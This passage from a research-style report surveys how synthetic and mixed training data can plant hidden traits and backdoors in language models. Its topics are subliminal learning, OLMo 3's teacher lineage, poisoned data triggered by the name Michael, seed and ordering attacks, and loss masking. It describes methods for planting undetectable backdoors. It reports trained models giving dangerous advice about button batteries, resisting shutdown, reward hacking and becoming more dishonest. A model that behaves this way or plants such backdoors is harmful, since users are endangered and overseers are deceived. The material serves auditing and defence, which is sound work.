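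*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) examines whether the numbers carry meaning. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines, for instance, because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, damaging the model's weights should weaken the transfer. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. They conclude that accidental structure in the shared weights plays a key role, though they tried only this kind of noise.

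The two studies conflict on one point, whether students of a prompted teacher learn anything like a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found that they did not, while Blank and colleagues found that they did. The studies used different models, so both findings may be correct.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then wrote new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. Where frequencies carry the trait, an auditor could detect it by counting numbers, but only with a sample from an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison.

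These results also may not all apply to full-scale training. Most of the experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the method. Tang and colleagues have since produced it while updating all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA is not necessary. Nobody has established how strong the effect is when a developer trains all the weights of a large model.

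### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also ran the most systematic test of whether teacher and student must share a starting point for a trait to transfer. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that favoured a certain animal, then counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. They found far more of these students than chance could explain for every kind of teacher-student pair.

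| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. The last column overstates the effect between different models because it leaves out all the students that showed no clear effect. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after unusually long training that damaged the student's general ability.

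Traits passed more readily between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 model pairs. Draganov and colleagues also reported transfer between model families through ordinary prose, but Gisler and colleagues point out that some hints of the trait remained in that text after filtering.

Blank and colleagues looked for the same effect between Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. They steered OLMo 3 towards a trait and measured whether this improved its predictions of number lists written by a Qwen model with the same trait. The steering made the predictions worse. This suggests that the two models do not share the structure that would carry a trait from one to the other, but the evidence is indirect because OLMo 3 was not trained on the lists.

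### Freezing the file or writing it again

If the developer publishes the finished synthetic file, an auditor can reproduce the student from it without learning where the file came from. To check that, the auditor would have to generate the text again:

D_g = F(G(W_t, P, σ, E_t))

The synthetic part of the corpus, D_g, consists of the outputs that a filter, F, keeps from a text generation process, G. That process depends on the teacher's weights (W_t), the prompts (P, including any system prompt), the sampling settings and random seed (σ), and the arithmetic environment (E_t). An auditor needs all of these, along with G and F, to reproduce D_g exactly, because even a small rounding difference can change a sampled word and then everything after it.

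Regeneration would catch some subliminal data. Suppose a developer publishes number lists and the plain requests that supposedly produced them, but leaves out the system prompt about owls. An auditor who runs the plain requests will get different numbers. This mismatch proves the disclosure is false only if honestly disclosed data would regenerate exactly, because otherwise the developer can blame rounding.

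If the preference for owls is in the teacher's weights, however, the published prompts are complete. The auditor can use them to generate the same numbers and train the same student, and both will match the originals exactly, but the student will still prefer owls. Like Thompson's compiler, the teacher adds something to its output that doesn't appear in any of the material the auditor can read.

The auditor would next reproduce the teacher from its own corpus and recipe. That corpus may contain text from an older teacher, which raises the same question. The chain ends only at a model trained entirely on human-written text, or at one whose developer does not publish its training data.

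The filter may also be a model. The background section of *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a 2026 paper on detecting such effects, describes a method that passes on a trait without generating any text. A prompted teacher scores existing examples, and the student trains on those that best agree with the teacher. A corpus written entirely by humans could therefore carry a model's preference if a model chose what went into it.

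### Who wrote OLMo 3's training data

The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 is among the most open models of its size. Its developers released the training text and code and described where the text came from in unusual detail, so readers can trace the chain of teacher models.

After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, OLMo 3 went through *midtraining*, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens selected to improve maths, coding and reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources for this stage, and the datasets marked as synthetic add up to about 57.5 billion tokens. Five billion of these come from Flan, a collection that fits existing test questions into templates, so models probably wrote closer to half of the midtraining tokens. That is only about 1% of all the text the base model was trained on, but post-training then added millions of examples, many with answers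 from other models.

The table lists the main teachers that Ettinger and colleagues name. The token counts refer to midtraining.

| Teacher | What it wrote for OLMo 3 | Public weights | Public training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Rewritten maths pages (7.4 billion tokens); pairs of better and worse answers | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | Questions and answers about Wikipedia passages (3.0 billion) | Yes | No |
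| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Step-by-step reasoning on maths, code and precise instructions | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | Step-by-step reasoning for general chat and safety | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | Multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts (5.9 billion) | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reasoning on maths and programming tasks (1.0 billion); GPT-4.1 also wrote chat answers | No | No |
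| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Examples of searching the web and using other tools | No | No |

None of these teachers has public training data, so an auditor can trace the synthetic text to the teacher but no further. The auditor could download the weights of the Alibaba and DeepSeek models and try to regenerate the text. With the OpenAI models, the only option is to send the prompts to OpenAI's service while it still offers the same version. OLMo 3 also reuses synthetic datasets that other groups published, including one of reasoning generated by Google's Gemini, and tracing their origins takes another step.

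At least one teacher model itself learned from another model. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the strong factual knowledge of the smaller Qwen3 models to their having learned from Qwen's largest model. Nobody outside Alibaba can check what that largest model was trained on.

The OLMo 3 developers regenerated a maths dataset using a different teacher model. Another group had made the original, SwallowMath, by having Meta's Llama models rewrite maths pages from the web. Its licence was too restrictive for OLMo 3, so the developers had Qwen3 rewrite the same pages using the same prompt. In short training trials, the new version raised scores on a test of competition maths by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. The regeneration worked by the usual measure of success, but a maths test would not reveal whether changing the teacher had also changed other traits.

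The developers filtered out some visible traits by removing answers that mentioned other AI companies, and reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected what they call "Chinese political values". These filters seem sensible for catching openly stated views, but the dolphin experiment suggests that they would not stop a preference that persists when text is faithfully paraphrased.

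None of this shows that OLMo 3 has acquired a hidden trait. Its main teachers come from other model families, where transfer through text is usually weak, and Blank and colleagues' test is consistent with that. But OLMo 3 was trained on millions of examples, while demonstrations of subliminal learning typically use tens of thousands, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Experiments so far can't settle whether an effect too weak to notice in the laboratory would add up over that much text or be diluted by the variety of teachers and subjects.

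### Checking the teacher

Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating the teacher directly, since its conversation may clearly show a trait that can't be seen in its number lists. This is probably the most practical check, and it works even for a teacher available only as an online service. There is also some evidence for it. When Tang and colleagues varied the teachers' training and kept the students' training fixed, teachers with a stronger preference generally passed on more of it.

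But the teacher's test score can be a misleading guide to how much of a trait its students will acquire. In other experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears. Moving the sentences that expressed the preference from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. Writing those sentences in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but still reduced the transfer to students.

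The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, if the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise more than its probability of answering "emerald". Testers should therefore examine the student as well as the teacher, and check it for a range of related traits. If the teacher has a backdoor like the one triggered by women's names, ordinary tests will miss it in both models.

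### Recording the lineage and changing the family

Gisler and colleagues also recommend tracking provenance by recording which model wrote each document and what that model was built from. No experiment shows that this prevents transfer, but it identifies the riskiest case, in which the teacher and student have the same base model. Brand names can hide this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, has DeepSeek's name but started from Qwen's weights, so a developer who chose it as an outside teacher for a Qwen student might be using a closely related model.

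Using a teacher from another family has better experimental support, at least when the student sees only text. The Pythia and OLMo results in the table suggest that this greatly reduces the effect without eliminating it. The advice is much weaker if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In 13 of Tang and colleagues' 30 pairs, the effect was larger with a teacher from a different model than with one built from the student's own base. A teacher from another family also openly expresses its own views, which OLMo 3's developers appear to have noticed.

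### Auditing the gradients

A developer could also look for the trait in how the data would change the student. Hadley and Gultepe computed the average gradient that number lists from a biased teacher produce in the original model, before any training. When they created the bias with a steering vector, the gradient pointed partly towards that vector. The match was fairly clear in Google's Gemma and weaker in Llama. When they created the bias with a system prompt, they found nothing useful in either model. They also knew which animals to look for, and doubt that they would have recognised the signal otherwise.

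Newer methods try to work without a list of suspects. The text-optimization paper tries to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words, which could give an auditor something to test for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead compares how training changed the student's weights with directions that represent words in the base model, and identifies the acquired trait without the training data or the teacher. That would help when the teacher is secret, as long as the base model is public. So far the method has been used on the small set of weights that LoRA adds, while midtraining like OLMo 3's changes all of a model's weights and teaches it many things at once.

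## Training examples that are harmless alone and harmful together

Developers usually assemble a corpus from separate datasets, and checking each one separately can miss harm that appears only when they are combined. A reviewer can read a sample of a dataset, run a filter over the text, or train a small model on it and test how the model behaves. Trial training seems the most reliable of these checks because it can reveal effects, such as subliminal learning, that no reader would see. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets that pass trial training but still create a backdoor once a developer mixes them with clean data. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

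### Answering Michael in German

Their main experiment uses number lists, like the owl experiment. The team told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists, which contained no German, were the poison. The same model then wrote the clean lists without the German instruction, for users who had other names or gave none. The team trained fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of the two and asked them everyday questions, such as their favourite colour.

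Copies trained only on the poison never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the copies answered in German 72.0% of the time for questions from Michael and 0% of the time for everyone else. Longer training does not explain the change, because copies trained on the poison alone for just as many steps still never used German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

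They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share of poison. The copies never used German when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and used it most often (58.7% of the time) when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, German use peaked at 46.0% with 35% poison, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise and fall appeared both times. In earlier studies, clean data either weakened poison or made little difference, as with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

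### Reward hacking and other cases

A more worrying experiment used examples of *reward hacking*, getting a good score by exploiting how a task is graded. In one example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says the grade depends on the proportion of technical terms. The assistant replies with little more than a list of them.

Each of these examples came with an *inoculation prompt*, a system prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading. Developers use such prompts hoping the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, with a system prompt that told it to be a helpful assistant.

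The team then asked the models 56 questions unrelated to the training tasks. Under the inoculation prompt, 4.3% of the untrained model's answers were misaligned. Training on 970 poisoned examples raised this only to 6.7%, but when the team replaced 776 of those examples with clean ones, leaving 194 poisoned, the rate reached 15.7%. In one misaligned answer, the model trained on this mixture told a user that button batteries are safe to swallow and that there was no need to call anyone about a four-year-old who might have eaten one.

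Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the same model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, so a tester who used only that prompt would have noticed nothing. The increase under the inoculation prompt is modest, and it is slightly exaggerated because the team reported the worst of five saved versions from each run. By that measure, even models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4%.

The table compares these results with two experiments that used no teacher model.

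| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists written under a German instruction | Answering Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that are no longer in use, given to Michael | Answering Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking under an inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
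| Pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reading 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 when it has the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names came from an 1838 book and the digits from a standard image collection, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. The figures for bird names are probably too high because the AI judge was lenient. In the same experiment with a different model, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted, and only 55.5% showed a consistent 19th-century persona.

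The digit experiment is also a poor example of poison that seems harmless alone. Without the clean digits, the network read 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, which any tester would notice. Adding the clean digits removed this fault and left a backdoor that worked on more kinds of digit.

### Why clean examples strengthen the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always occur together, so the student cannot learn from them which one goes with German. Training tends to split the association between the two in the way that changes the student least. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the name is a single word, so connecting German with the task takes a smaller change.

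Let t be the credit that the student gives to the task and g the credit it gives to the trigger. On the poisoned lists, the two should add up to 1. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the student chooses t and g to minimise

5,000 (1 − t − g)² + 50 t² + 1,500 g²

The first term is the error on the poisoned lists. The other two penalize changes to the model, and they penalize credit to the trigger 30 times as heavily as credit to the task. Clarke and colleagues chose the values 50 and 1,500 for illustration. The minimum is at t = 0.96 and g = 0.03, so the task gets almost all the credit. An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the student shows only about 3% of the trait.

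Now add 100,000 clean lists. These contain the task without any link to German, so giving credit to the task causes an error on every one of them. The student now minimises

5,000 (1 − t − g)² + 100,050 t² + 1,500 g²

The minimum moves to t = 0.01 and g = 0.76. The student can no longer associate the behavior with the task, so it associates it with the trigger and answers Michael in German.

For p poisoned lists and n clean ones, the credit to the trigger is

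g = 1 / (1 + 1,500/p + 1,500/(50 + n))

Clean data alone cannot raise g above 1/(1 + 1,500/p). With p = 400 poisoned lists, that limit is 0.21. If German appears only above a certain level of credit, the limit would explain why the experiment needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, about 500 had a small effect, and 5,000 had a large one.

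The model also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help, because it does not contain the task. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. For the reward-hacking backdoor, however, general instructions did raise misalignment, to 9.7%, perhaps because they resembled the poisoned tasks, while maths problems left it at 6.0%.

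Measurements of internal activity in two of the trained copies fit this explanation. In the copy trained on poison alone, the activity shifted slightly towards German for every user. In the copy trained on the mixture, the shift was six times as large for Michael and very small for other users.

But the regression model wrongly predicts that no amount of poisoned data will work without clean data. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, the second model in the study, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. A trial on a small sample could therefore miss that the full dataset is harmful by itself.

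### Ordinary examples that add up to a harmful dataset

Some datasets do harm without any added clean data, even though each example looks innocent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. They also mention a December 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which individually innocuous biographical facts made a model broadly misaligned.

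Many people share a home town or a favourite composer, but a long enough list of such facts can point to one person. A model trained on the list may adopt that person's character. A filter that checks each fact separately has no basis for rejecting any of them. Clarke and colleagues describe a persona, from the same study, that a model learned from only 90 poisoned examples. When the researchers added 3,000 harmless examples, the persona appeared only with a trigger. The harmless examples would therefore have hidden the persona from anyone who tested without the trigger.

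Harm can also come from letting a biased teacher choose among existing examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a test in which a teacher picked 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers to make a model either misaligned or *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to agree with the user. The researchers trained five models on each selection, four of them unrelated to the teacher. All five showed more of the intended trait than they did after training on a random selection. A reviewer who approved all 740,000 pairs would have approved every pair in the harmful selections.

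In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for datasets whose individually harmless examples are harmful together. They found 6,575, each with about 150 questions and answers, and many looked as natural as real post-training data. Training on each dataset made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

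The team asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose a behaviour that each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, so an AI reviewer may be more useful than a human one. It scored this high partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

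These side effects are often small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. An exact replay would not reveal this instability, because it repeats the original random choices and so produces the original result. To learn whether a dataset reliably causes a behaviour, a reviewer has to train with several seeds.

Almost all of these datasets are artificial, but Ye and colleagues cite one from a commercial model, a dataset of business skills that increased dishonesty in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

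### What the approval of one dataset covers

Suppose a reviewer tests datasets A and B separately by training a copy of the base model W on each. This produces T′(W, A) and T′(W, B), where the notation omits the rest of the recipe. The developer then trains on both datasets and releases T′(W, A + B), which may behave differently from both models the reviewer tested. If A is the poisoned number lists and B is the clean ones, the reviewer will find nothing wrong with either dataset. The released model will still have a backdoor, and replaying the developer's run will reproduce that model exactly.

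The recipe can also determine whether the same data does harm. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists with different batch sizes. With 16, 32 or 64 examples in a batch, the model never answered Michael in German. With 256, the models from two of the three runs did so up to 24% of the time. In tests on Gemma, a simpler *optimizer* (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) prevented the backdoor altogether.

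The effect of training data also depends on the starting model. In Betley and colleagues' study, training on the old bird names alone gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona but had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B. Whether training data is benign therefore depends on the whole corpus, the training recipe and the starting model. A certificate can list the checks a dataset passed, but the certificate's publisher does not know what other data a developer will add or which model the developer will train.

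Nobody knows how often this problem occurs in practice. Clarke and colleagues built their poison deliberately, and their language models had only 4 and 8 billion weights. They did not test pretraining, and most of their experiments used LoRA. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the model learned the German backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it in six.

An attacker could exploit the effect by publishing only the poisoned dataset and leaving developers to add ordinary examples of the same task. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the effect could also occur by accident if a student learns from several specialised teachers, one of which has an unwanted trait. That teacher's subject would act as the trigger, and the other teachers' answers would be the clean data. The student would then show the trait only when someone asked about that subject.

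Reviewers can search a published corpus for such combinations. The poison needs a feature that the clean examples lack, so a reviewer could compare datasets with similar tasks and list the words or phrases that are common in one and rare in the others. "Michael" and the inoculation prompt would both appear on the list, but it could be long because real datasets also differ in many harmless ways. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates and tags, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this on real datasets. Both measures require access to all the datasets in the mixture, which the publisher of a single dataset does not have.

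## Harm placed in the recipe instead of the data

A reviewer who tested the complete mixture of datasets and found nothing wrong still could not be sure that training on it would be harmless. The recipe determines the random numbers used in training, the order of the data, and which parts of the data the model learns from. A developer can misuse any of these without changing the data itself.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

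*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any rejection into an approval by slightly altering the application, and it could sell this service to applicants.

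The company could plant a backdoor by adding a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nobody without the key could find an input that sets off the check, but an exact replay would expose it, because honest training would not have produced it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that replay can miss, in which the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draws.

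The algorithm, called *random Fourier features*, trains a network with one hidden layer. If x is the list of numbers that describes an applicant, the network computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights, wᵢ. The sign of the total determines whether the loan is approved.

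The dishonest company first chooses a secret list of numbers, k, as its key. It then draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an application turns the angle inside each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The total therefore also changes sign, which flips the decision regardless of the output weights that training produced. The proof assumes that the total is never extremely close to zero. The key can leave most of the application unchanged, for example by altering only about 100 of 10,000 inputs.

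Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one. Let h be an honestly trained model, h̃ a backdoored one, and A a test that examines a model and answers 0 or 1. The difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the size of the problem, n, grows. This must hold for every test that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In the strongest version, which this backdoor satisfies, the test can read all the weights. Giving it the training data and the random draws does not help. But the proof describes what happens as n grows, and does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable at any particular size.

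The proof also depends on an unproven assumption about two problems involving *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The first is to estimate the shortest distance between any two points, and the second is to find a full set of short steps between points in independent directions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no quantum computer can solve both problems in polynomial time, even approximately. Anyone who could tell the rigged draws from honest ones could use the same method to solve both.

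### Whether the lattice assumption still holds

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that attacks some problems on extremely large lattices much faster than earlier methods. The algorithm exploits *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The backdoor proof uses arbitrary lattices, which need not have these patterns. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, according to a group of cryptographers (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind those systems.

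CIRG gives the attack's running time as roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so extending this attack to all lattices would not refute it. Such an extension might still make rigged draws easier to detect at realistic sizes.

Two earlier claims threatened the assumption more directly. In April 2024, a researcher announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for *learning with errors*, a problem closely related to the one in the backdoor proof. An update to *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) quotes the researcher admitting that one step had a bug with no known fix. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three other researchers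 soon proved that the algorithm could not work, even with a better analysis.

Anthropic and OpenAI also announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), they said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which include two lattice systems.

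The assumption therefore still appears to hold. Even if it turned out to be false, Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar backdoor for another kind of one-layer network. That backdoor relies instead on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

### Publishing the draws or a seed

Suppose the company publishes s, the random choices in the training equation, as a long file containing every draw. The bank can replay the training with that file and get exactly the same weights, but it learns nothing about the backdoor, because no efficient test can distinguish the rigged draws from honest ones.

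If the company has to derive every draw from a short seed, using a public random number generator, it can no longer choose each gᵢ to suit its key. For a draw made this way, gᵢ · k falls within 0.05 of a whole number plus a half about one time in ten, so the chance that 1,000 draws all do so is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Trying a trillion seeds would make almost no difference. The company could instead look for a key that fits the draws it gets, but the same key has to work for nearly all of them, and the network needs many more draws than the key has numbers to adjust.

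The random number generator also has to be trustworthy. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a standard generator that turned out to contain a backdoor. An auditor should insist on a well-studied generator that the developer did not design.

A developer who chooses the seed can still try many and keep a convenient one. A million tries will probably produce a given result that has a one-in-a-million chance. For example, a developer might want three particular documents to appear in the last 1% of training, so that later text has little time to weaken their effect. About one seed in a million would put all three there, and the developer could find it by computing the order for each seed, without training a model. Doing the same for 250 documents would take about 10⁵⁰⁰ tries.

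Deriving the seed from a hash of the corpus, as Choi and colleagues recommend, stops a developer from planning around a known seed. But the developer can still search through seeds, because changing one comma in the corpus produces another one to try.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the randomness, the trainer could prove that it drew the numbers honestly, or several servers could generate them together. A public model has no single client, so joint generation seems the most suitable:

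1. The developer publishes hashes of the corpus, the code and the settings.
2. Several outside parties each choose a secret random number and publish its hash.
3. They reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. Everyone computes the seed from the combined numbers.

Nobody can choose the seed if at least one party is honest and all of them reveal their numbers. The last party to reveal could calculate the seed early and withhold its number, so the rules should cover that case in advance. The developer should also publish a list of abandoned runs, because otherwise it could keep cancelling runs and requesting new seeds until it got one it liked. Open-1B's developers chose their seed, 42, themselves.

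It is unclear whether rigged random draws could plant a lasting backdoor in a language model, because training changes nearly all of the model's weights. The backdoored network that Goldwasser and colleagues describe keeps its random hidden layer fixed, and they leave open whether the backdoor would survive if that layer were trained too. Using an independent seed takes little effort, so developers can do it without waiting for an answer.

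An independent seed also removes one of the few ways to hide a backdoor cryptographically. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot hide one this way using only the labels of poisoned examples, such as the answers paired with particular prompts. Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger. A defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the original model could not have learned it either.

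Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples already labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model usually has none. The proof also does not cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around a secret key.

### The order of harmless examples

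The seed often determines the order of the training data as well as the starting weights. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a model by changing only this order.

Order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose a model with weights θ trains on batch A and then on batch B. Its new weights are approximately

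θ − η(∇L_A + ∇L_B) + η² H_B ∇L_A

where H_B describes how B's gradient changes when the weights change. Training on B first would replace the last term with η² H_A ∇L_B. The difference is small for one pair of batches, but an attacker can arrange thousands of them so that the differences add up.

Shumailov and colleagues sorted the training data by how badly a small second model predicted it. In some runs they reordered whole batches, and in others they sorted individual examples, which also changed what each batch contained. The table gives the range of test accuracy across four sorting patterns.

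| Task | Normal order | Whole batches sorted | Individual examples sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| Small images in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| News stories by topic (AGNews) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures come from the best version saved during each run. For the sorted images in the last column, that version was saved during the first pass through the data, when the attacker was still collecting examples. Once the sorting began, accuracy fell almost to chance. The news classifier was much more resistant, and sorting whole batches did not clearly harm it.

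The team also planted backdoors using unaltered images. They started with a poisoned batch that would teach the trigger, then looked for ordinary images that would change the weights in nearly the same way. A network trained on such batches gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of triggered images when the attacker could inspect the network, and for 68% when the attacker could not. With altered training images, the rate was 99%. The first two rates varied widely, with reported margins of 13 and 19 percentage points. The attacker also needs to control which images the network sees, since some may appear repeatedly and others not at all.

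The method resembles data forging, but here the network really does train on the harmless images. The record is accurate, so a replay matches.

A replay would reveal that an attacker had secretly changed the data order, for example by tampering with the disk or operating system that supplies the data, because an auditor who used the published order on a clean machine would get different weights. But if the manipulated order is part of the published recipe, the auditor will reproduce its effects. An order sorted by difficulty might not look suspicious, since researchers also sort data this way to help models learn, a technique called *curriculum learning*. A simple shuffle with an independently chosen seed would prevent the manipulation.

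These experiments trained fairly small classifiers on the same data many times. They don't show how much an attacker could achieve by reordering the text for a large language model that is trained on most of it only once.

### Choosing which random numbers to learn

A recipe can also change a model by leaving parts of the data out of the *loss*, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. A *mask* lists the omitted parts. The model still reads the masked tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them. Masks have ordinary uses. For instance, developers training an assistant often mask the user's questions so that it learns only to write the answers.

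Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used a mask to change a model's stated favourite animal. Unlike most experiments on subliminal learning, theirs used no teacher model. Each training prompt was a request to continue a list of numbers, and a simple program filled in the replies with random numbers from 0 to 999.

Their main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta:

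1. They trained a copy of the model on all 19,990 examples.
2. They used this copy's gradients to estimate how much learning each number would push the model towards answering "elephant" instead of one of 16 other animals.
3. They masked the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly away from elephants.
4. They trained a fresh copy on the same examples with this mask, then asked it 200 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

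The original model named elephants in 17% of its answers, and the model trained with the mask did so in 80%. Masking the same share of numbers at random left the rate at about 18% to 21%. When Long and Paulo masked the numbers that pushed most strongly towards elephants, the model almost never named elephants.

The same method raised how often the model chose cats from 2% to 54%, lions from 13% to 47% and wolves from 4% to 45%. It worked poorly for animals the model rarely chose. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only about 6% to 8%, and polar bears barely changed.

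Masking 1% of the numbers raised the elephant rate to 22%, masking 10% raised it to 50%, and masking half raised it to its peak of 92%. When the researchers ranked the numbers by estimated influence and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% at one end to 50% at the other, so the effect did not come from a few unusually powerful numbers.

The most effective numbers depend heavily on the model, and they differ even between versions made with the same recipe but a different seed or data order. Estimates from the original model, before any training on the random numbers, were much less useful. Using them to mask the numbers that pushed the model away from elephants raised the rate only to about 25% to 28%. The method works best on models that treat a number such as 713 as a single token.

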